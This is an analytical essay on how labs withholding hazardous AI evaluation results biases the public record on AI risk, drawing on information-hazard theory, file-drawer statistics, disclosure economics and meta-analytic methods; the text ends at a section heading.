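# How withholding dangerous results skews the public evidence on AI risk

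## What gets withheld, and why it could distort the record

Companies, universities and independent testers run experiments to learn whether AI systems could help people do serious harm, for example by finding exploitable flaws in software or by coaching a beginner through work on a dangerous virus. Only some of the results are published. In some cases, an organisation holds results back because its staff fear that publication would help someone cause the harm they were studying, which is called withholding for hazard. Lawmakers, journalists and outside researchers have to judge the danger from the published results alone.

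Withholding dangerous results makes a lack of published evidence hard to interpret. Someone who finds no published findings that AI can help with a certain kind of attack cannot tell whether researchers tested for it and found nothing, which would be some reassurance, whether nobody tested for it, or whether somebody found it and withheld the result.

Two bodies of work, which developed separately, bear on the problem. One concerns dangerous knowledge. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be hazardous. So can a general idea, because a well-prepared person can work out the details, and sometimes just showing that something is possible is enough help. Drawing attention to facts already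 in print can also make them more dangerous, because it narrows an adversary's search through countless ways of doing harm.

The other body of work comes from statistics and concerns studies that go unpublished because their results seem uninteresting. Researchers call completed but unpublished studies the file drawer. The 1979 paper *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results* described the extreme case. When no real effect exists, about one study in twenty will still pass the usual test of statistical significance by luck. Journals might then contain only that 5 percent, while the 95 percent that found nothing remain unpublished.

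Withholding studies distorts the public record when a study's findings affect its chance of appearing, which is how the Catalog of Bias entry *Publication bias* defines that term. If researchers withheld studies at random, fewer would be published, but those would still fairly represent the whole. Withholding results because they are hazardous is an unusual kind of publication bias because it removes the most interesting results instead of the dullest.

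### The finding, its size and its method

Researchers who withhold something seldom withhold everything. They can leave out how they obtained a result, how large the effect was, or that they found anything at all.

In an invented example, a team asks 200 beginners to attempt a laboratory task. Twenty of the 100 who have only a search engine succeed, as do 45 of the 100 who also have an AI system. The team publishes both figures but withholds the task, the instructions it gave the system and the techniques it used to get good answers. A reader who accepts the figures arrives at the same estimate as the team, a gain of 25 percentage points. Hiding the method does not bias that estimate, as long as the team would have published the figures whatever they were.

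Readers cannot check the estimate, because nobody outside the team can repeat the trial, notice that the task was much easier than the dangerous work it stood for, or find out that the team tried ten sets of instructions and reported the best. The estimate is unbiased, but in practice that may not help, because readers who discount claims they cannot check will discount a true alarm along with the false ones.

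When a report withholds the size of an effect, readers can only place it within a range. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), whose 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, suggests that developers might tell one another when a model passes certain thresholds of dangerous capability, and that the thresholds could be set high enough to avoid sharing fine detail. A model reported as not passing a high threshold could have no dangerous ability or fall just short of the threshold. Readers who take "not passed" to mean "harmless" will underestimate the models that fall just short.

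The skew is worst when researchers hide that a finding exists, because the public list of known dangers is then incomplete and readers can't tell that anything is missing. Bostrom's distinctions between types of information hazard show why a careful person might do this. Keeping the data back is enough when the hazard lies in the data, but if the idea itself is hazardous, announcing the result gives it away, however little detail is included. Bostrom also warns that an adversary who discovers an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. He gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

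Researchers probably withhold more in some fields than in others. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing risky research helps defenders more than attackers. The answer depends largely on whether a fix exists and how easily it spreads. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically, so publishing a flaw tends to help defenders, at least once the company has had time to respond. Publishing how to make a virus that has no vaccine helps defenders far less. If researchers act on this reasoning, the open literature on AI will cover software attacks more fully than biological ones, and readers who compare the two dangers by counting papers will get the comparison wrong.

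### Reasons for silence

Danger is only one of the reasons for leaving a result unpublished, and the reasons do not all pull the same way.

| Motive | What tends to stay unpublished | Likely effect on the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Findings that a system can help cause serious harm | Understates risk |
| Trade secrecy | Strong abilities, and the techniques behind them | Mostly understates risk |
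| Reputation | Findings that make a product look unsafe | Understates risk, unless the danger is good publicity |
| Legal exposure | Incidents and known defects | Understates risk |
| A dull null result | Tests that found no danger | Overstates risk |
| Lack of time | Whatever the researcher ranks lowest | Little skew, or overstates risk if striking results come first |

Trade secrecy belongs with hazard because the same test results can be sensitive for both reasons. As Shevlane and colleagues point out, a model's dangerous capabilities often rise with its general ones, so a rival could learn from a safety test's results that it is falling behind. The table includes the word "mostly" because a company might also keep a good safety technique secret, which would make AI look more dangerous than it is.

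The effect of reputation is harder to predict. A developer has an interest in burying a finding that embarrasses it, but saying that a system is too dangerous to release also implies that the system is impressive. Concern for reputation can also stop academics from doing the research at all. Bostrom notes that serious scholars may avoid a subject that attracts crackpots, for fear of looking flaky.

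Researchers have measured the more mundane reasons for not publishing, but in other fields. In *Why Are Medical and Health-Related Studies Not Being Published?*, Song, Loke and Hooper (2014) reviewed 54 surveys that asked investigators why their work had not been published. The most common reason was lack of time or low priority, which accounted for a median of 33 percent of unpublished studies. Unimportant or negative results accounted for 12 percent, fear of rejection for another 12 percent, and trouble with a sponsor or funder for 9 percent, though that last figure comes from only four surveys. Rejection by a journal accounted for just 6 percent. In the median survey, investigators had never submitted 85 percent of the unpublished studies to a journal. The review's categories do not include danger to the public.

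These reasons are self-reported, and "no time" is an easy one to give. Song and colleagues observe that a busy researcher has every incentive to write up the wonderful results and let the negative ones wait. Some researchers who cite lack of time may therefore have put off writing up a study because its result was null.

A stronger test sets aside the stated reasons and counts which studies were published. *Publication bias in the social sciences* (2014) followed 221 survey experiments that researchers had run through a single programme funded by the US National Science Foundation. The programme had a record of every study, so the investigators could count the published ones against a complete list, which most work on the subject lacks. Studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than studies with null results. Poor quality is an unlikely explanation,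 because every proposal had passed rigorous peer review before the experiment ran. If AI researchers behave at all similarly, many tests that found no danger have gone unpublished.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a result was withheld to prevent misuse or to protect a commercial advantage. Early advocates of restraint in AI publishing anticipated this problem. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how criminals and hostile states might use AI, said that AI researchers at the time usually withheld results to protect intellectual property, and warned against using misuse as an excuse when the real concern was competition. The Partnership on AI, a multi-stakeholder organisation, later included this among the scenarios it hoped to prevent: a company adopts an overly strict release policy, supposedly out of responsibility, that in fact protects its intellectual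 property. Missing detail is also weak evidence of motive. According to Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, few laboratories consistently published everything needed to rerun their work, often for practical and commercial reasons.

Hazard, secrecy, embarrassment and fear of lawsuits mostly keep the same sort of finding out of the public record, so telling these motives apart matters much less for judging the record than for deciding what to do about the gap. A company protecting its market share should not get the same deference as one protecting the public.

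### How the practice reached AI, 2018 to 2023

Machine learning began with a strong habit of openness. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or forgo publication for security reasons, but didn't settle the question. OpenAI tried to answer it a year later.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page or more of coherent text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presented test scores, sample texts and a technical paper, but OpenAI withheld the full model, its training data and the training code. It said it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and repeated an earlier prediction that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Over nine months it released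 four versions of increasing size. According to MIT Technology Review, the first was about 8 percent as large as the full model and the second about a quarter. Selected research partners studied the largest versions in the meantime. This approach became known as staged release.

Critics of the decision to hold the model back disagreed about what was wrong with it. Whittlestone and Ovadya report that the researcher Zachary Lipton suggested it was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show how easily a malicious group could do the same. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, at first objected that such models were not dangerous. When Socher's own team later released a model in full, the argument was instead that the models did carry dangers and that researchers needed open access to guard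 against them. Shevlane and Dafoe, who traced the dispute, thought both sides had relied too heavily on ideas from computer security, where a published flaw usually has a fix.

Outsiders also could not check OpenAI's claims about the full GPT-2 model. OpenAI wrote that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics. It acknowledged in a footnote that staff had hand-picked the printed samples, but said they believed the samples were fairly representative. Readers could try only a much smaller model, and some thought the claims about the full one were marketing.

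The episode prompted a short burst of work on publication norms. Whittlestone and Ovadya broke the decision down into what to release, when, and to whom. Partnership on AI suggested that a researcher might share an insight while withholding the trained model that embodied it. Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed keeping a record of papers rejected as too risky, with their subfield and institution, which would have shown how many alarming findings went unpublished. It also proposed giving authors extra pages for negative results, which would have brought some reassuring findings into print.

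Staged release proved hard to carry out. Stability AI tried a version of it in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, but the model leaked within 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

All of this concerned models, data and code. OpenAI had withheld an artifact but publicized the finding, so the public record of what such systems could do lost little. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* raised concerns about the findings themselves. By 2023 developers had begun deliberately testing models for dangerous abilities, and the paper warned that the results might spur investment in new weapons or cyberattacks. It compared this to the atom bomb, whose most valuable secret in the 1940s was reputedly that it could be built. It also advised caution with the test questions, because someone could train a model on them, and with techniques for drawing out a model's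 hidden abilities.

The same paper argues at length for reporting. It calls on developers to share worrying results with other developers, outside parties or regulators, to open their risk assessments to criticism before release, and to give policymakers vivid demonstrations of what the systems could do. It acknowledges that these aims do not fit together easily. Developers have since written their own rules about what to disclose, but in 2023 they still largely decided case by case.

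### Two hypotheses

There are two opposite accounts of the published evidence on AI risk. One is that it understates the danger, because the people who find the most alarming results have the best reasons to keep them quiet. The other is that it overstates the danger, because tests in which an AI system does something frightening get published, while tests in which nothing happens do not.

If the first account is right, withheld findings that later come out should tend to be worse than what was in print at the time, whereas the second predicts that a complete list of studies would show the missing ones were mostly dull. Both could be true, in which case the record would lose its most alarming and its most reassuring results, and the direction of the error would depend on which loss was larger. For now, the second account has better numerical support, because social scientists have counted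 their null results. A similar count for the first would require a list of findings that people withheld as dangerous, and those people have strong reason not to publish one.

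## Theory: which way the bias runs, and what silence tells a reader

Whether the published record makes AI look too safe or too dangerous depends on which results go unpublished, and how often. A short formula gives the size and direction of the bias in the published results. A reader also has to decide what to infer when a laboratory has published nothing. Economists have studied that problem since about 1980, mostly in the case of sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do.

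### The size and direction of the error

Give every completed study a number, x, for how much danger it found, with higher numbers meaning more danger. The publication probability, w(x), is the chance that a study with result x appears in public. If laboratories publish everything, w(x) is 1 for every result. If they withhold everything above some level, w(x) drops to 0 at that level. The average of the published results is then

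published mean = E[x · w(x)] / E[w(x)]

E is the average over all completed studies, including unpublished ones. The denominator, E[w(x)], is therefore the share of all studies that are published. The numerator is the average result after weighting each one by its chance of publication, so a result with no chance of publication contributes nothing.

Subtracting the true mean, E[x], gives the error:

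published mean − true mean = Cov(x, w) / E[w]

Cov(x, w) is the covariance between a study's result and its chance of publication, defined as E[x · w] − E[x] · E[w]. Dividing that definition by E[w] gives the formula. When more dangerous results are less likely to be published, the covariance is negative and the published average is too low. The reverse is true when they are more likely to be published. The size of the bias also depends on the share of studies published, because a given covariance shifts the published average five times as far when a tenth of studies are published as when half are.

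If researchers withhold studies at random, the covariance is zero and so is the error. Frankel and Kasy (2022), in *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, proved that published estimates are biased under any rule in which the estimate affects the chance of publication. A journal can still favour precise studies over imprecise ones without skewing the results, because that rule depends only on a study's design. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that never publishes trials involving viruses, whatever they show, leaves a gap in the record but does not bias the rest of it. The laboratory would bias the record if it published those trials only when the AI system turned out to be no help.

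Readers rarely know w(x). Statisticians have tried to estimate it from published data, as in *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (2017), but an invented example with a known w(x) shows more clearly what goes wrong.

Suppose results follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and laboratories withhold everything above 1 as hazardous. They then withhold about 16 percent of results. The covariance between a result and its publication is −0.242. Dividing that by the share published, 0.841, gives a published mean of about −0.29 instead of the true mean of 0. Someone who takes the literature at face value will think AI somewhat safer than it is, and will also think no study has found a result above 1.

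Now suppose that the same laboratories also leave results below 0 unpublished, because tests that found little are too dull to write up. Only the 34 percent of results between 0 and 1 are published. The covariance is now +0.157 and the share published is 0.341, so the published mean is about +0.46. The published mean now overstates the danger by more than it understated it before, yet the share of results above 1 still appears to be zero.

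| What laboratories publish | Share of studies in print | Published mean | Apparent share of results above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 0 | 16% |
| Everything up to 1 | 84% | −0.29 | 0% |
| Only results between 0 and 1 | 34% | +0.46 | 0% |
| Only results between −1 and 1 | 68% | 0 | 0% |
| Everything above 0 | 50% | +0.80 | 32% |

If laboratories publish only results between −1 and 1, cutting off both ends equally, the published average is exactly right but the record contains no dangerous results. So the average can err in either direction, or not at all, while the dangerous tail stays hidden. An accurate average is little help to someone trying to prevent a rare catastrophe, because the tail matters most for that purpose.

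The last row of the table shows the case that people worried about hype have in mind. Nobody withholds results because they are dangerous, dull results go unpublished, and dangerous results make up twice their true share of the literature.

Most real cases probably lie between these extremes, since some dangerous results do get out. The record understates the share of dangerous results whenever they are less likely to be published than results as a whole. If the laboratories that publish everything between 0 and 1 and nothing below 0 also published one in ten of their results above 1, dangerous results would make up about 4 percent of the record, against a true figure of 16 percent. The share would be right if they published about 41 percent of their dangerous results, and too large if they published more. Even for the tail, then, either hypothesis about the record could be right, depending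 on how strict the withholding is compared with the neglect of dull results.

Leaving dull results unpublished can raise the proportion of published findings that are dangerous, but not the number. A lawmaker who asks how many kinds of serious harm researchers have demonstrated will therefore get an answer that is too low if laboratories withhold the evidence for any of them, unless some of the published reports of harm are false.

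Withholding for hazard also removes the results that would be most useful for policy. Frankel and Kasy asked what a journal with limited space should print if its only aim were to help the public make good decisions. Their answer was the extreme results, because a finding that leaves policy where it was costs space and changes nothing. If the government is choosing a tax rate, say, the journal should print estimates far above or far below what people already expected. If the choice is whether to start a programme that people would otherwise reject, it should print the results that are good enough to change their minds. (In a version of the model where more evidence arrives later, precise null results also earn a place, because they protect against being misled by noise.)

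Their model assumes that every publication has the same cost. For hazardous findings, the cost probably rises with the value, since the result that would most change a regulator's mind may also be the one that would most help an attacker. Withholding that result may then be the right choice for the world, but it still leaves the regulator with a poor sample of the evidence.

### Why sellers should find it hard to keep quiet

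The formula describes published results. The natural starting point for interpreting silence is a result economists call unravelling, which implies that in the right conditions nobody can gain by hiding bad news.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. Each box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number, the buyers know that the seller knows it, and the seller can be vague but can't lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should assume exactly six. The seller gains nothing by being vague and might as well state the true number.

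Smith's Stanford University teaching slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, show the same process in stages. Suppose that students' grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and only those with 3.8 or more tell employers. The silent students then average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by speaking up. Once they do, the remaining silent students average 2.45, and everyone above 2.45 wants to speak up too. This continues until only the worst student has no reason to disclose.

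Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion in *Good News and Bad News* about a salesman who has several pieces of data on a product and can report or conceal each one but can't falsify any. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever the salesman leaves out is as unfavourable as it could be, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

The argument is encouraging when applied to AI, because it implies that regulators could infer hidden test results without seeing them. Developers want regulators to believe that their systems are safe, so the developer with the safest results would publish first. The next safest would follow to avoid being grouped with the rest, and soon only the most dangerous system would have no published results.

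The argument needs strong assumptions. Readers must know that the developer has results, and the developer must be able to prove what it says at no cost. Milgrom points out that the buyer in the model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which a reader of a company's safety report would find hard to do. Milgrom also considered a case in which the buyer can absorb only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. A developer that summarises forty tests by describing the six most reassuring would fit this case. The argument also assumes that readers are as suspicious as the theory requires, which experiments can test.

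### Having nothing to disclose

Withholding bad news is much easier to sustain when some of those who stay silent have an innocent reason. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers often withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price but would not help a competitor. One explanation, as Smith sets it out, is that a manager may have no information and be unable to prove it. Investors who hear nothing can't tell whether the manager is uninformed, in which case the firm is probably average, or is hiding bad news. They therefore value the firm somewhere in between, which is more than they would if they knew the bad news.

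The students' grades show how much protection this gives. Suppose one student in five has no grade average, perhaps because their school doesn't calculate one, but is otherwise typical. Everyone with an average below about 2.62 now stays silent. Employers who hear nothing assume 2.62, because the silent group mixes ungraded students, who would have averaged 3.0, with weak students, who average about 2.31. If half of all students had no average, the cutoff would rise to 2.83. In general, people can withhold a wider range of bad results when more of the population has nothing to disclose.

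A developer that hasn't tested whether its model could help with a biological attack is like the ungraded student. If many developers skip that test, one that ran it and got a worrying result can stay quiet, and readers may assume it never ran the test. This works less well as testing becomes routine. Once everyone knows that a large developer runs a certain test before every release, its silence no longer plausibly means that it didn't run the test.

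Parties may also stay silent because disclosure is costly, even when everyone knows they are informed. In models that Smith attributes to Jovanovic and Verrecchia, the cost arises either because proof is expensive or because competitors learn from the disclosure. Parties with only moderately good news then stay silent because disclosing it isn't worth the cost. Readers still lower their estimate of silent parties, but they can't assume the worst of all of them.

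### Whether "too hazardous to publish" works as an excuse

A developer who refuses to publish a result on the grounds that it is hazardous reveals more than Dye's silent managers do, if the excuse is taken literally. If a result is hazardous because it shows that a system can help cause serious harm, only a developer with such a result can honestly give that excuse. A regulator who believes the developer learns the main thing that publication would have revealed, although not the details. The excuse therefore rules out good news, which an ungraded student's silence does not.

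Citing danger as the reason for silence does help a developer hide bad results when developers with reassuring results can cite it too. They may do so honestly, because to show convincingly that a model failed to help anyone work on a dangerous virus, a developer might have to publish the tasks, the instructions given to the model and the points at which people got stuck. Some of that would be useful to an attacker whatever the outcome of the test. Smith notes that the silent manager in Dye's model can also represent someone who is informed but has no credible way to convey the information. A developer with reassuring results from a dangerous test is in that position, because it could announce the headline result but readers would have to take its word.

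A developer can also withhold results dishonestly, citing public safety to protect a trade secret, as *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* warned, or to avoid embarrassment. The more developers do this, the less readers can infer when a developer cites safety, and the harder it is to identify those hiding something terrible.

A developer could also try to make its silence uninformative by announcing that it will never comment on biological tests, whatever they find. If it kept to that rule, readers could infer nothing about the results from its silence. But the rule is hard to keep, because a developer with a good result has a strong reason to mention it to a nervous regulator. After one exception, readers will wonder about the tests it doesn't mention, and the unravelling argument applies again. A blanket rule probably works only if the developer adopts it before seeing any results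 and cannot easily abandon it.

Readers also have to know what the silent party counts as good news, because unravelling begins with the party that has the best news. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018), a publication of Columbia Law School, gives the example of a politician deciding whether to release old tax returns. Voters might prefer a high income, as a sign of success, or a low one, as an excuse for having paid little tax. The politician's uncertainty about this isn't enough to stop unravelling, because the politician can still rank the possible disclosures by their expected payoff. Readers who don't know that ranking have more trouble interpreting silence.

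AI developers have mixed audiences of this sort. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) begins with Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". If investors reward a frightening capability and regulators punish it, outsiders can't be sure whether a silent developer is hiding a dangerous system or a disappointing one.

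So the excuse works to the extent that harmless parties also use it. Because this is a matter of degree, probability is the natural way to handle it.

### Reading silence with probabilities

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an AI system is dangerous, and knows that its developer would withhold a dangerous result 90 percent of the time. If the developer says nothing, what the reader should now believe depends on how often the developer would also have withheld a safe result, which people seldom ask about.

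Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, and the results for 90 of those stay unpublished. If 20 percent of safe results also stay unpublished, 180 of the 900 safe systems produce silence. Of the 270 silent cases, 90 are then dangerous, so silence raises the probability of danger from 10 percent to 33 percent. If 80 percent of safe results stay unpublished, 720 safe systems produce silence, and the probability rises only to 11 percent, even though the developer treats dangerous results the same way in both cases.

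What a reader can infer from silence depends on the ratio of the rate of silence for dangerous results to the rate for safe ones, which is 4.5 in the suspicious case and about 1.1 in the other. If safe results went unreported more often than dangerous ones, the ratio would fall below 1 and silence would be mildly reassuring. Tests that nobody ran, that nobody had time to write up or that were too dull to publish all raise the rate of silence in safe cases. The file drawer therefore removes reassuring results from the record and makes the silence around dangerous ones harder to interpret.

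Frankel and Kasy give the general rule. Write q for the chance that a relevant study exists, θ for the true state of the world and p for the chance that a study gets published. After seeing no publication, the reader should multiply the prior probability of each θ by

(1 − q · E[p | θ]) / (1 − q · E[p])

The numerator is the chance of seeing no study if θ is the truth, and the denominator is the overall chance of seeing no study. When no study appears, readers should therefore put more weight on states of the world in which studies tend not to appear. Frankel and Kasy compare this reader with a naive one, who does not update when no study appears. The naive reader is nearly right when q is close to zero, because the absence of a study means very little if hardly anyone runs them. The naive reader's error grows as dangerous-capability testing becomes more common.

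Readers usually won't know the rate of safe silence either. A reader who thinks 20 and 80 percent are equally likely should use 50 percent, which gives a 17 percent chance of danger in the example. Silences from different laboratories may not be independent evidence. If two laboratories had separately tested for the same danger, each with the suspicious pattern of publication, their joint silence would raise the probability of danger to 69 percent, assuming each decided independently whether to publish. If both were following the same industry norm, the second silence would add much less evidence.

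In Ding's model, silence can be slightly reassuring even when most dangerous findings go unpublished. As in Dye's account, laboratories without verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability have nothing to publish. A warning helps defenders protect themselves, but a competitor may take it as a sign that the laboratory has made progress and speed up in response. Laboratories with the most valuable leads lose the most when this happens, so they withhold true findings more often.

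In Ding's numerical example, 20 percent of projects turn up a dangerous capability. With a moderate reward for reporting, advanced laboratories publish about 18 percent of their dangerous findings and the others about 28 percent, so nearly four-fifths of dangerous findings never appear. A reader who hears nothing from a laboratory should still lower the probability that its project found a dangerous capability from 20 percent to about 16 percent, because every laboratory without a dangerous finding is silent too. Ding chose the numbers for illustration. The laboratories in the model withhold findings because they fear competitors, but the same arithmetic would apply if they feared misuse instead.

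In this example, unlike the simple version, public warnings also underrepresent advanced laboratories, which make 70 percent of the dangerous findings but issue only 60 percent of the warnings. Readers who judge the field by these warnings will think that the laboratories finding these dangers are less advanced than they are. Larger rewards lead to more reports, but they can also make the competitor more likely to accelerate after each one.

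If a developer publishes nearly all its safe results, a regulator can infer from its silence that something is probably wrong, and so can a would-be attacker. The attacker still won't know the details, but when the idea itself is dangerous, the silence reveals part of the secret. A developer in that position has a reason to publish fewer of its safe results, which would protect the secret but leave everyone else less informed.

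### Who loses from a biased record

If a careful reader can correct for silence, publication bias may do little harm. Heesen and Bright (2025) consider this objection in *Publication bias is bad for science if not necessarily scientists*. They assume, in the objection's favor, an ideal scientist who reasons perfectly and knows exactly which results get published, and then ask whether even this scientist would want the bias removed.

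In their main example, journals publish a result only if it is far enough from zero, in either direction, to be statistically significant. A naive reader treats the published results as a fair sample and becomes confident in the wrong answer as more of them arrive. The ideal scientist corrects for this rule by giving more weight to small effects, and converges on the truth.

This part of the argument also applies when laboratories withhold results because they are hazardous, but the correction runs in the opposite direction. A reader who knows that laboratories withhold every result above 1, and that results vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1, can infer a true mean of 0 from a published mean of −0.29. Each reassuring study deserves less weight than it seems to, because only reassuring studies are published. However, the calculation assumes that results follow a bell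 curve, even above the cutoff, where the reader can't observe any.

Heesen and Bright also show that the ideal scientist sometimes prefers the biased record. Each extra study takes time to read. If the scientist needs to know only whether an effect is positive or negative, one extreme result can be enough, and many middling ones add little. However little time reading takes, a strict enough threshold for publication makes the scientist better off seeing only the significant study. They regard this as proof that such cases are possible, and admit that the circumstances are somewhat contrived.

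That defence fails for hazardous results. It depends on journals publishing extreme findings and dropping uninformative ones, whereas withholding for hazard removes extreme findings and leaves middling ones. Even an ideal scientist, who might have found ordinary publication bias convenient in such a case, must then judge whether a danger is real from many weak clues, without the result that would have settled the question.

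Heesen and Bright conclude that publication bias is worth fighting even if scientists can cope with it, because most of the benefits of science reach society through what they call go-betweens, such as journalists, civil servants and consultants, who use research without taking part in it. Go-betweens are less likely than scientists to know what goes unpublished, and so more likely to read the literature naively. In simulations where the reader had to estimate the size of an effect, not just its direction, the naive reader always did worse than the informed one. In two of the four settings they plotted, publishing everything was best at every reading cost shown. In the other two, it was best only when the cost of reading was low enough, and the naive reader gained from it over a wider range of costs than the informed reader did.

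Many more readers are badly placed when the missing results are hazardous. Heesen and Bright suggest that scientists might know their field's publication habits from experience and from studies that have counted unpublished results. An academic outside an AI company has no experience of its internal decisions about hazard, and no comparable count exists, so even a professor of computer science may be a go-between here. Most of the people who know the rule for withholding results are the ones who apply it, and they already have the results.

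Heesen and Bright note that, as a literature grows, readers who don't know the rule can still learn what bias shaped it from the pattern of published results. Readers who have ruled out the actual form of bias in advance generally can't do this. Someone trained to look for missing null results, who has never considered that the most striking results might be missing, could study the AI literature for years and keep correcting in the wrong direction. The method also works best with many comparable studies, and there may be only a handful on any one dangerous capability.

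The harm that Heesen and Bright describe therefore applies here too, and is probably worse, but their remedy is harder to apply. They favour measures such as compulsory preregistration, in which researchers publicly record a study before running it, so that outsiders know which studies took place and ideally what they found. They weigh the benefits mainly against the time and effort required of scientists. Publishing a hazardous result, however, might help an attacker harm people, and a go-between's need for a fair sample doesn't automatically outweigh those people's safety. A register that listed each test without its result would at least show how many tests had been run, but it would be safe only where the entries themselves didn't point an attacker towards the danger.

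## Statistics: can file-drawer methods recover results withheld for danger?

Statisticians have been trying to correct for the file drawer for about half a century. They designed nearly all their methods for cases where null results are missing, which makes effects look larger than they are. Some of the methods also work when laboratories withhold the largest effects instead, but only if a few of those effects are still published or someone has counted the tests.

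### How many hidden studies would change the answer

*Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) credits the psychologist Robert Rosenthal with coining the term "file drawer problem" in 1979. Rosenthal also devised a way to calculate how many unpublished null studies it would take to cancel out the positive results in a published literature, a number now called the fail-safe N.

The calculation starts from each study's Z score, which is its result divided by its standard error, a measure of how far chance alone is likely to move the result. If there is no real effect, Z will exceed 1.645 only 5 percent of the time. To combine k studies, an analyst adds up their Z scores and divides by the square root of k. Hidden studies whose Z scores average zero leave the sum unchanged but increase the number of studies, so they pull the combined score down. It falls to 1.645 when the number of hidden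 studies is

N = (sum of Z)² / 2.706 − k

The 2.706 is 1.645 squared. If eight published studies each have a Z score of 2, the scores sum to 16 and N is about 87. Rosenthal suggested treating a finding as robust if N was greater than 5k + 10, which is 50 here, so the finding would count as robust.

Suppose that the eight published studies found nothing, with Z scores that sum to zero, and that laboratories have withheld m studies, each with a Z score of 2. The combined score is then 2m / √(8 + m). Two withheld studies give 1.26, which is too low to be significant, but three give 1.81, which is significant. By comparison, it takes 87 hidden null studies to make the combined result of a positive literature of the same size nonsignificant.

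The numbers differ so much because a hidden null only dilutes the evidence for an effect, while a hidden positive result adds to it. The gap widens as the literature grows. Cancelling 80 published studies with Z scores of 2 would take nearly 9,400 hidden nulls, but overturning 80 published nulls would take only eight hidden studies with Z scores of 2. A single hidden result with a Z score of 5 would outweigh eight published nulls. Dull unpublished results offer a little protection. With another 40 nulls in file drawers, overturning those eight published nulls would take seven hidden studies with Z scores of 2 instead of three.

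The fail-safe N reassures people because 87 forgotten studies of one question are hard to imagine, but one company could plausibly be withholding three. The calculation doesn't show that any such studies exist, and a significant combined score shows only that there is some effect, which might be too small to matter. Still, anyone who cites eight null results as evidence of safety is assuming that almost no studies have been withheld.

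### Looking for a lopsided record

Other methods look for traces of missing studies in the published ones. Many begin with a funnel plot, a chart of each study's result against its precision. Large, precise studies should cluster near the true effect and small ones scatter widely on both sides, forming a symmetrical funnel. If small studies are published only when they find something striking, one side of the wide end will be empty.

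Egger's regression is a test based on this idea. The analyst fits a straight line relating each study's Z score to its precision, and if the line doesn't pass through zero, some results may be missing. Trim-and-fill is meant to correct for the missing results as well. The analyst removes the unmatched studies from the crowded side of the funnel, estimates where the centre now lies, then puts them back along with an invented mirror image of each.

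Both methods can be used whichever side of the funnel plot is missing studies. If laboratories withheld large effects, small published studies would tend to show unusually low effects, and an analyst could set trim-and-fill to add the missing studies on the high side. Trim-and-fill also assumes that the missing studies are the most extreme ones on their side, which is a fair description of results withheld as dangerous.

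If researchers leave dull results unpublished and laboratories withhold dangerous ones, both sides of the funnel lose studies, and the two biases can cancel out and leave it looking balanced. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy point out in *Identification of and correction for publication bias* that Egger-type regressions can't detect some forms of selection. They also warn against the common practice of reading a corrected effect off the fitted line. When publication is selective, the true relationship is curved, so a straight line generally gives a biased answer.

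These methods also rely on the missing studies being less precise than the published ones, and can miss withheld results when they aren't. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* drew funnel plots for 12 drugs and found no visible sign that small trials showed larger benefits for any of them, although 23 of the 74 trials were unpublished. The likely reason is that the unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, so they were missing from all parts of the funnel. The original investigation of those trials, *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008), reported a median of 153 patients in published trials and 146 in unpublished ones.

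Funnel-plot tests also have little power and can mislead when there are fewer than ten studies, which is why a 2026 clinical review, *Occupational therapy improves functional recovery and reduces delirium in critically ill adults*, left them out. Research on AI misuse has barely reached that number. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) listed nine public evaluations of whether language models help people with harmful tasks. Drawing a funnel plot requires each study's sample size and numerical result, but only two of the nine gave both. The three that reported the largest gains all left out the sample size.

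Even hundreds of papers may not be enough to settle whether results are missing. In an automated review of experiments on people working with AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. The funnel plot of how much AI improved people's performance was lopsided, but trim-and-fill added no studies. They say this can't fully resolve the concern. Their review covered only peer-reviewed papers, so it would have excluded most company reports even if they had given all the necessary figures.

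### Estimating the publication rule

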